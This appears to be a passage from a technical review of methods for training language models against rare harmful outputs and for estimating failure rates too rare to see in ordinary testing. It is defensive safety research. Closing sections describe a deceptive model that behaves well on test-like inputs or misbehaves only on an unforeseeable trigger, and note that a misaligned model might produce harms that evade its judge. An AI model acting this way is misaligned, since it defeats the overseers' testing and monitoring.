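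This is the CVaR formula with the signs reversed, since a high reward is good. With $\alpha = 0.2$ and a threshold of 2, replies with rewards of 3 and 5 both count as 2, while a reward of 1 counts as −3 and a reward of 0 as −8. Training therefore strongly pushes the model to avoid bad replies, without pushing it to improve replies that already meet the threshold.

The researchers compared this gradient-based method with the simpler method of selecting the worst replies, using Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained separate models at each risk level for film reviews, toxic text and harmful requests. The gradient-based method gave better CVaR scores in most cases. Its advantage may come partly from setting a threshold for each prompt, whereas the original selection method ranks the whole batch together.

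The researchers mainly wanted a single model whose $\alpha$ the user can change after training. This model scored slightly below the separately trained ones and took about 8% longer to train than one model with a fixed $\alpha$. They give no rule for choosing $\alpha$, and they warn that a very cautious setting can make a model less helpful in low-risk uses.

Results for the simpler selection method show how $\alpha$ affects average quality. In the table, higher scores are better, and the average score over the worst 80% is close to the full average.

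| Test | Trained on worst 10%: score on worst 20% | Trained on worst 10%: score on worst 80% | Trained on worst 90%: score on worst 20% | Trained on worst 90%: score on worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 8.48 | 9.14 | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Film reviews | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Toxic text | −0.105 | −0.086 | −0.292 | −0.094 |

On harmful requests and toxic text, training on the worst 10% gave better scores even on the worst 80%. On film reviews it gave a lower score on the worst 80%, although the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. The score for harmful requests measures only harm, so a model could become less useful without scoring worse.

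Unlike the batch method, this objective takes the worst replies to each prompt and then averages over prompts. It therefore targets rare outputs without giving extra weight to rare prompts. Suppose 99 prompts always get a reward of 1 and one prompt always gets −10. Each prompt's worst replies score the same as its typical ones, so the objective equals the ordinary average, 0.89.

### Training on the worst group

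Researchers had earlier addressed rare kinds of input by dividing the training data into groups. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues tested in 2019, minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $P_g$ for the data in group $g$, and $\ell$ for the loss on input $x$ with label $y$. In practice, the training program keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high. It multiplies each example's loss by its group's weight before updating the network. This takes about as long as ordinary training, but someone has to decide which groups matter and label every training example with its group.

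The method's main difficulty is that once a network fits all of its training data, no group still has a high loss that would earn it more weight. In the fully trained CelebA networks, worst-group accuracy on new pictures was 41.1% whether the objective was average loss or worst-group loss.

Group DRO worked much better with regularization, either the strong penalty or the early stopping that kept the networks from fitting every training example. The table shows the early-stopped networks' accuracy on new data. In MultiNLI, the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

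| Dataset | Average-loss training: all groups | Average-loss training: worst group | Group DRO: all groups | Group DRO: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | 94.6% | 25.0% | 91.8% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% | 66.0% | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Accuracy on the worst group rose by 12 to 79 points, while average accuracy fell by no more than 3. Like the strong-penalty result, this supports the claim about the average-loss objective for networks that don't fit all their training data.

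Giving rare groups a fixed extra weight was less reliable than group DRO. With each method tuned, fixed weights raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 88.0%, close to the 91.4% for group DRO. On MultiNLI they reached 64.8%, compared with 77.7% for group DRO and 66.4% for ordinary training. The fixed weights seem to have overemphasized the rare group at the expense of others, whereas group DRO shifts weight to another group when that group does worse. Replay that gives safety examples their own term in the loss is a similar kind of reweighting.

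Because models generalize worse from small groups, Sagawa and colleagues also added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of examples in the group and $C$ is a constant. This term is ten times larger for a group of 100 examples than for a group of 10,000. On Waterbirds with the strong penalty, adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

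For a chatbot, the groups could be dangerous requests, suspicious but harmless requests, and ordinary ones. The method would then address rare prompts, but only the kinds its developer had thought to include. It would not single out a rare bad reply to a common prompt, because it averages the loss within each group.

### Difficult parts of an answer

A reply can be good except for one bad step. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) presents a method, DRTO, that gives more weight to the worst parts of a reply and needs no group labels. DRTO divides each reply into up to eight spans of at least 16 tokens. It cuts at tokens the model gave a probability below 5%, since these often mark the start of a new step.

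The program then averages the training loss within each span. This is a reinforcement-learning loss, not the next-token loss, and it is high where the reward signal rates the model's choices as worse than expected. One version gives each span a weight proportional to $e^{\lambda L}$, where $L$ is its loss and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to favor bad spans. If a reply has four spans with losses of 0, 0, 0 and 1, and $\lambda = 1$, the last span gets 48% of the weight instead of 25%. A second version minimizes

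$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$$

where $\bar L$ is the average span loss, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation and $\rho$ sets the strength of the effect.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on 10,000 math problems. Compared with the same training without the extra weights, the second version raised accuracy on grade-school problems from 73.2% to 78.7% and on harder competition problems from 18.0% to 22.4%. When it treated each reply as a single span, accuracy on the competition problems was only 18.6%, so dividing the replies seems to have helped. Training took 16% longer.

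This did not lower average quality much. When the researchers trained and tested on the same set of grade-school problems, both versions scored within half a point of ordinary training. On one benchmark in a separate coding experiment, the second version scored 69.0%, up from 60.6% without the weights but still slightly below the 69.4% from basic supervised fine-tuning. Each result comes from a single training run.

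DRTO addresses difficult parts of replies that the model already writes. It doesn't search for rare prompts, and it can't give more weight to a rare output that never appears in training. Jin and colleagues tested it on reasoning rather than refusals and offer no guarantee against the worst safety failures.

### Weighting mistakes by their consequences

A high loss doesn't necessarily mean a harmful mistake. In air traffic control, confusing two altitudes can cause a collision, while getting a controller's title wrong may hardly matter. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) builds this difference into the training loss.

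They first asked 40 air traffic controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate how serious various mistakes would be. From the ratings they derived scoring weights of 1.0 for an aircraft's call sign, altitude or runway, 0.8 for its heading and 0.4 for a radio frequency. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to extract such details from controllers' instructions, using the loss

$$\frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}$$

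where $\ell_i$ is the ordinary loss on token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is larger for details with more serious consequences.

Their main score also penalizes serious omissions heavily. When the model correctly identifies an action in an instruction, its score for that action is about $0.00001^m$, where $m$ is the missed share of the total weight. In one example, an answer with the wrong altitude kept 68% of the weight but scored 0.02. An answer that named the wrong controller kept 92% and scored 0.39.

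| Measure on 500 instructions | Ordinary loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Main score, weighted by consequence | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| Ordinary F1 score, all details equal | 0.700 | 0.772 |
| Instructions extracted without error | 39.6% | 58.4% |
| Headings found | 20.8% | 67.7% |

Training with the weighted loss gave better results on every measure, including the one that treats all details equally. But it ran for three passes through the data, while training with the ordinary loss ran for only two. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra training, and the improvement on the measure that treats all details equally makes this more likely. The large improvement on headings is easier to attribute to the weights, since headings were among the most heavily weighted details.

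In a second task, the model judged how dangerous it would be if a pilot repeated an instruction incorrectly. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B underestimated the danger in 15.7% of cases and chose the right level in 38.2%. In the remaining 46.1%, it overestimated the danger or gave an unusable answer. After weighted fine-tuning, it underestimated the danger in 8.3% of cases and chose the right level in 90.6%, so overestimates and unusable answers fell to about 1%. These results don't show what the weights contributed, because Chang and colleagues did not report results for fine-tuning with an ordinary loss on this task.

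This method targets serious mistakes, whether or not they are rare. Call signs, for example, appear in 89% of the test instructions. Experts have to decide how much each kind of mistake matters, and someone has to mark the relevant details in the training answers.

### Searching for rare bad outputs

Reweighting can't help with a bad output that training never samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, address this with RePULSe, which trains a second model to find such outputs. For each prompt, the second model tries to match the distribution

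$$\sigma(y) \propto p(y)\,e^{-\beta r(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the main model's probability of giving reply $y$, $r(y)$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly to favor bad replies. Suppose that a harmful reply has a probability of one in a million and a reward of −5, while all other replies have a reward of 5. With $\beta = 1$, the harmful reply's share rises by a factor of about 22,000, to 2%. Training can then find it regularly.

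Each training step has four parts:

1. The main model writes replies, and ordinary reinforcement learning makes those with high rewards more likely.
2. The second model, called the proposal, writes its own replies. The program weights each by $p(y)e^{-\beta r(y)}$ divided by the proposal's probability of writing it, to correct for differences between the proposal and $\sigma$.
3. Training lowers the main model's probability of giving these replies, in proportion to their weights.
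4. Training also updates the proposal to follow $\sigma$, which changes as the main model improves.

For the last part, the researchers use the forward KL divergence from $\sigma$ to the proposal so that the proposal covers as many kinds of bad reply as possible.

The first experiment with RePULSe used a tiny model that continued the phrase "This man is a" with up to two tokens. The outputs were short enough to calculate the exact total probability of an offensive word. Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first but then made little progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

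Two larger experiments used models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, 20,000 training prompts and replies of up to 20 or 100 tokens. The prompts included ordinary requests and attempts to provoke harmful answers. The experiments compared RePULSe with standard reinforcement learning, versions that penalized low rewards more heavily, and a version that looked for bad replies only among the main model's own samples. RePULSe generally gave a better tradeoff between average performance and the rate of bad outputs, although with the smaller model its advantage appeared only when bad outputs were already rare.

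RePULSe needs about twice as much computation per step because both models write replies. To keep the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues allowed every method the same number of samples, so RePULSe made half as many updates to the main model. RePULSe still worked with fewer updates because the main model had nearly finished improving. In other tests with a weaker penalty for changing the model, training took longer to level off, and ordinary methods with twice as many updates did much better than RePULSe.

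RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. The researchers added automatically optimized text to ten harmful prompts and sampled 1,000 replies to each. They counted an attack as successful if even one reply had a very low reward. Fewer attacks succeeded against the models trained with RePULSe, but ten prompts are too few for a precise comparison.

The method addresses rare outputs, and developers can apply it to any prompts they choose. A reward model identifies the bad outputs, so nobody needs to list them in advance. However, finding them may be harder in a well-trained model, because the proposal model has little to learn from when bad outputs are extremely rare. The larger experiments also tested each trained model on only 10,000 to 50,000 replies, too few to confirm a failure rate near one in a million. If the main model is capable, the proposal model is itself a risk,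 because its purpose is to write the replies that the main model should avoid.

### Noisy labels and over-refusal

Training on the worst outcomes also gives more weight to mistakes in the data. Suppose 10,000 training examples include 100 that are unusual but correct and 500 that are mislabeled, and a model has the same high loss on all 600. The mislabeled examples get 5% of the weight in an ordinary average, but 83% in an average over the worst 6%. A high loss can't distinguish the two kinds, as D'souza and colleagues found with unusual and mislabeled images.

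Group DRO is less exposed to this problem because it averages within each group, so a few wrong labels in a large group have little effect. Sagawa and colleagues chose groups partly because allowing too many worst cases can make a model prepare for implausible ones. Their supplementary tests suggest that the method still works when examples are grouped somewhat inaccurately, but a small group with many wrong labels could dominate training.

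In the methods that use a reward model, the errors come from its scores. If the reward model gives a harmless reply a very low score, CVaR training and RePULSe will both concentrate on that reply. Zhao and colleagues used a strict cutoff when they counted bad outputs, because many replies with moderately low scores were merely nonsensical or irrelevant. They applied the cutoff only in testing, so it didn't protect training from such errors.

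Whether training on the worst outcomes reduces over-refusal depends on what the reward model scores. If it scores only harm, a needless refusal gets a good score and is never among the worst outcomes. If it also penalizes unhelpful answers, the worst outcomes will include some needless refusals, and training will reduce those too. The RePULSe experiments mixed ordinary and harmful prompts, so a fall in average reward could have revealed some loss of helpfulness, but they included no separate count of refusals.

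Giving refusals extra weight in the next-token loss can cause over-refusal directly. If the data contain answer $y$ with probability $p(y)$ and the loss gives it weight $w(y)$, the best possible model gives that answer with probability

$$q(y) = \frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'} w(y')\,p(y')}$$

If 10% of the replies to a borderline request are refusals and the developer gives refusals nine times the weight of other replies, the model that minimizes the weighted loss refuses half the time. If every reply in the data is a refusal, the weight doesn't change the optimum, which may be one reason Luo and colleagues saw little effect when they doubled the weight of selected examples.

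Weighting prompts instead of answers avoids this shift. If every reply to a borderline request has the same extra weight, the model with the lowest loss still refuses 10% of the time, but errors in that rate increase the loss more.

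## Estimating failures too rare to see in ordinary testing

A model that fails once in a million replies will almost certainly pass a test of a few thousand prompts. Several methods from 2026 estimate such low rates with far fewer samples than direct testing needs, mostly by studying a related model that fails more often. The results look good where researchers could check them, but those checks cover either failures that occur at least once in about 100,000 tries or artificial events, such as the appearance of a particular word.

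### The cost of plain sampling

If a model fails at rate $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A thousand trials without a failure rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure, and at that rate a billion queries would still produce about 1,000 failures.

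Measuring a failure rate takes more trials than bounding it. With $n$ trials and a failure rate of $p$, the relative standard error of a simple count is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a 10% error requires about 100 observed failures. For a rate of one in a million, that means about 100 million trials.

Testers often collect only one reply per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can miss in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent five chat models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak wording. The table compares one greedily decoded reply per request with 10,000 randomly sampled replies.

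| Model | Requests with a harmful single reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B look equally safe on single replies, but Llama eventually gave a harmful answer to more of the requests.

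### Sampling from a less cautious model

Importance sampling draws replies from a different model, called the proposal, that fails more often, and then corrects for the difference. RePULSe uses a similar correction during training. For a fixed prompt, let $p(x)$ be the probability that the tested model gives reply $x$, and $q(x)$ the probability that the proposal gives it. Let $h(x)$ be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 otherwise. With $k$ replies from the proposal, the estimated failure rate is

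$$\hat P = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

The ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ is the reply's weight. A program can calculate it by running both models on the reply and multiplying the token probabilities.

For example, a tested model might give a harmful reply once in 10,000 tries, while the proposal gives one once in five. If every harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely under the proposal, each has a weight of $1/2{,}000 = 0.0005$. Among 500 replies from the proposal, about 100 are harmful, so the estimate is $100 \times 0.0005/500 = 0.0001$, with a relative standard error of about 9%. If the 500 replies came from the tested model instead, there would be a 95% chance that none were harmful. Plain sampling would need 1.25 million replies to reach the same 9% error.

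Real savings are much smaller because the weights vary. Angell and colleagues' proposals were versions of each tested model with weakened safety behavior. A more strongly altered version gives harmful replies more often, but it resembles the original less, which makes the weights more uneven. The researchers compared many settings on a tenth of the requests and chose the one they expected to give the most stable estimates.

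The method matched plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and the gains were largest where the behavior was rarest.

The researchers checked these estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request, excluding requests that produced no harmful samples. A single harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The direct samples could not confirm the estimates far below one in a million, including one of five in a trillion.

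### Extending a trend to the original model

A method from May 2026 also uses a less safety-trained variant, but it samples from a series of mixtures of that variant and the original model. At each token, it averages the two models' raw scores, with weight $\alpha$ on the original and $1 - \alpha$ on the variant. The researchers found that the logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rose, once the rate was below 50%. They could therefore measure the rate at lower values of $\alpha$, where compliance was common, and extend the line to $\alpha = 1$ to estimate the original model's rate.

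If a mixture complies 30% of the time at $\alpha = 0.4$, 10% at 0.5 and 3% at 0.6, the rate falls about tenfold for every 0.2 increase in $\alpha$. Extending this trend to the original model, at $\alpha = 1$, gives a rate of about 0.03%. A hundred samples per mixture can reveal the first three rates, but a hundred samples from the original model would probably contain no failures.

The researchers tested the method on Qwen 3 4B with harmful prompts from HarmBench. They took the prompts on which the model never complied in 100 tries, then ran each one 100,000 times to separate those on which it sometimes complied from those on which it never did. The method distinguished these two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many samples, and better than importance sampling did.

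This shows that the method can rank prompts by risk, but it is weaker evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. Estimates that were all ten times too low would separate the groups just as well. The straight line is also only an observed pattern. If the rate in the example fell tenfold at each step beyond $\alpha = 0.6$, the true rate would be three in a million, a hundredth of the estimate.

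### Events as rare as one in a billion

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (September 2026) estimated probabilities as low as one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce a chosen event more often, then used that copy as the proposal for importance sampling. During training, a penalty kept the copy close to the original and grew stronger whenever the importance weights became too uneven.

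Measuring a one-in-a-billion event by counting would take about 100 billion samples for a 10% error. To get reliable reference values, the researchers mostly used events whose probability they could find another way, such as the appearance of a particular token $v$ in an output of $L$ tokens. For each text $y$ that the original model writes, they calculated

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} p(v \mid y_{<\ell})\,\mathbb{1}[v \notin y_{<\ell}]$$

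This adds up the probability of $v$ at each position until $v$ appears. The average over many texts equals the probability of the event, and every text contributes to that average, even if $v$ never appears in it. For example, if a token has a probability of two in 100 billion at each of 50 positions, the sum is one in a billion.

The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters. For one group of events, with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million in 50-token GPT-2 outputs, their method typically needed about 1,100 samples to put 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability. Plain sampling needed 92 million. The method reduced computation about 950-fold, after counting the computation used to train the copy.

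The method did less well on more complicated events. When three words all had to appear, in any order, it reduced computation at most 11-fold. For the most common such event, which had a probability of 0.7%, it used about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

None of the events was a realistic harm. A single token also gives the training program an unusually clear signal, because the model assigns the token a probability at every step. For an AI agent that might gain extra permissions and delete important data, Yang and colleagues suggest training the copy toward a necessary step, such as issuing the delete command. Their preliminary experiments suggest that this broader kind of signal can work, but that errors grow as the signal matches the event less closely.

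### Failures that the proposal rarely produces

Importance sampling can go badly wrong if the proposal fails in different ways from the tested model. Consider a model with two kinds of harmful reply:

| | Tested model | Proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply A | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 5 | 0.00005 |
| Harmful reply B | 9 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 9 |

The true failure rate is one in 10,000. In 99.5% of tests with 500 samples, B never appears and the estimate is close to one in 100,000, ten times too low. In the other 0.5%, a single B raises the estimate to about 1.8%, 180 times too high. Over many tests, the estimates average out to the true rate.

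Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If $P$ is the true failure rate and $r$ is the proposal's failure rate, then

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat P)}{P^2} = \frac{1}{k}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $\chi^2$ measures how much the mix of failures differs between the two models. It is zero if the proposal makes every failure more likely by the same factor. In the example it is about 16,200, which gives a standard error of nearly 13 times the true rate. Plain sampling, also with 500 replies, has a standard error of about 4.5 times the true rate, so the proposal makes the estimate less reliable.

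A tester would probably not notice, because as long as B is absent, every harmful reply in the sample has the same weight and the usual check for uneven weights gives a perfect result. Yang and colleagues warn that testers cannot use the observed weights to confirm that a proposal covers failures nobody has seen. Angell and colleagues blend their proposals with the original model so that the proposal can produce any reply the original can, but a failure that is rare in both models is still rare in the blend.

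Extrapolation has a similar weakness. If the less safe variant mostly gives reply A, the trend across the mixtures may describe A and miss B. Testers could compare estimates from several variants. A large disagreement would reveal a problem, but agreement would not rule one out.

### Judges that err more often than the model

When failures are rare, a judge's false alarms can outnumber them. If a model gives a harmful reply once in 100,000 tries, and the judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the measured rate is about 100 times the true one. Taking more samples makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct this error. Missed harms distort the estimate less, since missing half of them only halves it.

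In the quantization audit, two judge models disagreed on about one reply in ten. Many of those replies may have been borderline, but such frequent disagreement gives little reason to trust a measured failure rate of one in a million.

The figures for 10,000 replies per request are also sensitive to such mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" reply to 63% of requests, even if the model never failed. The result for Olmo 3 suggests the judge was more reliable than this, at least on Olmo's replies. If all of Olmo's 17.9% came from mistakes spread evenly over the requests, the judge would have wrongly flagged about one reply in 50,000. Other models' replies could be harder to judge.

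People can check many of these errors by hand, because few replies are flagged. With importance sampling, they should start with the flagged replies that have the largest weights, since these affect the estimate most. Checking flagged replies doesn't help with harms that the judge misses. Angell and colleagues point out that a misaligned model, if capable enough, might produce harmful replies that evade detection.

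### Different prompts, different tails

An estimate for one prompt may not apply even to a paraphrase of it. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. The rewordings kept the meaning and did not try to defeat the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama 3.1 8B's estimated probability of a harmful reply was about one in eight million. The highest estimate among the 25 rewordings of that request was 28%.

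A failure rate for a whole population of prompts depends on how often each one comes up. In the earlier notation, where $\mu(c)$ is the frequency of prompt $c$, the overall rate is

$$P_\mu = \sum_c \mu(c)\,P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

Changing $\mu$ changes the rate, even if the model stays the same.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) makes this dependence explicit. Its method, RareTrap, draws 200 random numbers from a normal distribution and converts them into a 40-token prompt using a surrogate model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in that model. This fixes the probability of every possible prompt, so the tail can be defined as the share of these prompts that produce a reply beyond a chosen level of severity. The method needs only the tested model's replies, not its weights.

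To reach rare replies, RareTrap keeps the most severe tenth of its results, generates new prompts near those, and repeats. In a test of very long replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the cutoff for the longest tenth rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then to 8,118. In the last round, 33.5% of replies reached the target of 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.335$, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 replies. Plain sampling with the same number of replies would have found about one that long.

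The next table gives the estimated share of replies that are at least 20,000 tokens long. Each model received prompts built from its own token representations and prompts built from those of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model.

| Tested model | Prompts built from its own representations | Prompts built from Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
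| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

Nemotron's rate fell nearly 60-fold with the second set of prompts, while Mistral's rose. A developer can still compare models fairly by giving them all the same distribution of prompts. But 40-token strings chosen this way are unlike ordinary requests, and Eshra and colleagues call their results "controlled reference measures", not estimates of how often users will see the behavior. The estimates agreed with direct sampling in four comparisons, but the researchers had no such check for much rarer events. They also studied only overlong and repetitive replies, which a program can measure without a judge.

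Prompts also change after release, as users find new uses for a model and attackers look for weak points. If a model fails half the time on a kind of prompt that makes up one in 10,000 test prompts, those prompts cause, on average, one failure per 20,000 test prompts. If they become ten times as common after release, they cause one failure per 2,000 prompts.

Testing can miss a rare kind of prompt even when the distribution doesn't change between testing and deployment. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the example of a kind of dangerous prompt that occurs once in a hundred million prompts. A test set of a million would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about a hundred.

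One study examined a forecasting method by Jones and colleagues, which gives each test prompt a risk score, fits a line to the highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts. The study used the method to forecast the highest probability, across real user prompts marked as toxic, that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

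Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its highest risks easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 without making the models less safe. Angell and colleagues had more success forecasting with an unmodified model, but they randomly split the same set of rewordings into test and deployment prompts.

### Estimating risk from the model's internals

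Searching for bad inputs can prove that a model is unsafe, but the Alignment Research Center argues that it can't establish that a model is safe. Users may try inputs that the testers never considered, and attackers may search with more resources. A deceptive model may also behave well on inputs that look like tests. The $3/n$ bound doesn't apply to the results of such a search, because it covers only prompts drawn independently from the distribution of interest.

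The Alignment Research Center proposes estimating the probability of failure from the network's structure, without having to find a failure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which an output counts as catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once. If each holds for one input in a million and the three are independent, the probability of catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. Roughly estimating the three rates separately takes about three million samples, whereas observing the combination directly would take around $10^{18}$.

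Real networks will rarely divide so neatly. One of the center's general methods describes the first layer's activations with a simple probability distribution, uses it to calculate an approximate distribution for the next layer, and continues to the output. This can lose information about how different parts of the network are related. For example, a network might calculate the same complicated yes-or-no value twice and check that the two results match. They always match, but a method that has lost the connection between them treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

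The center's early experiments did not beat importance sampling. In May 2026 it reported a clearer success in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network, and these had random, untrained weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best methods sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. For events 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with similar computation, the error in the estimated probability was sometimes below 30%.

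The method depends on the weights being random, so it doesn't yet work on trained networks, let alone language models. Training creates relationships between activations that the current approximations ignore. The center hopes to track these relationships by updating an explanation of the network alongside each training step.

If estimates based on a model's weights worked, developers could train the model to lower its estimated risk. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out that such an estimate could include a rare but very harmful event that ordinary training never samples. The center has trained a small network on this kind of estimate, but it did no better than ordinary training.

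A former researcher at the center doubts that the approach can produce realistic probabilities. In *Low Probability Estimation*, he considers a model that behaves catastrophically only when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind. If each property appears in two prompts out of 10,000 and the three are independent, all three occur together in about eight prompts per trillion. If they always appear together, the rate is two in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. The true rate depends on what people write, which the model's weights may not reveal. The center replies that an estimate needs to reflect only what the model itself has learned about how the properties are related. He says that after a year at the center he still could not explain what that standard means.

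He is more hopeful about using rough estimates as a training signal, since an estimate can help reduce a risk without being an accurate probability. But he notes that a deceptive model could misbehave only on a signal that testers can't produce in advance, such as the prime factors of a number too large for anyone to factor today. Any distribution of prompts that testers could write down would give that signal almost no probability, so even a perfect estimate of the risk would be close to zero. The center acknowledges this problem and has not solved it.
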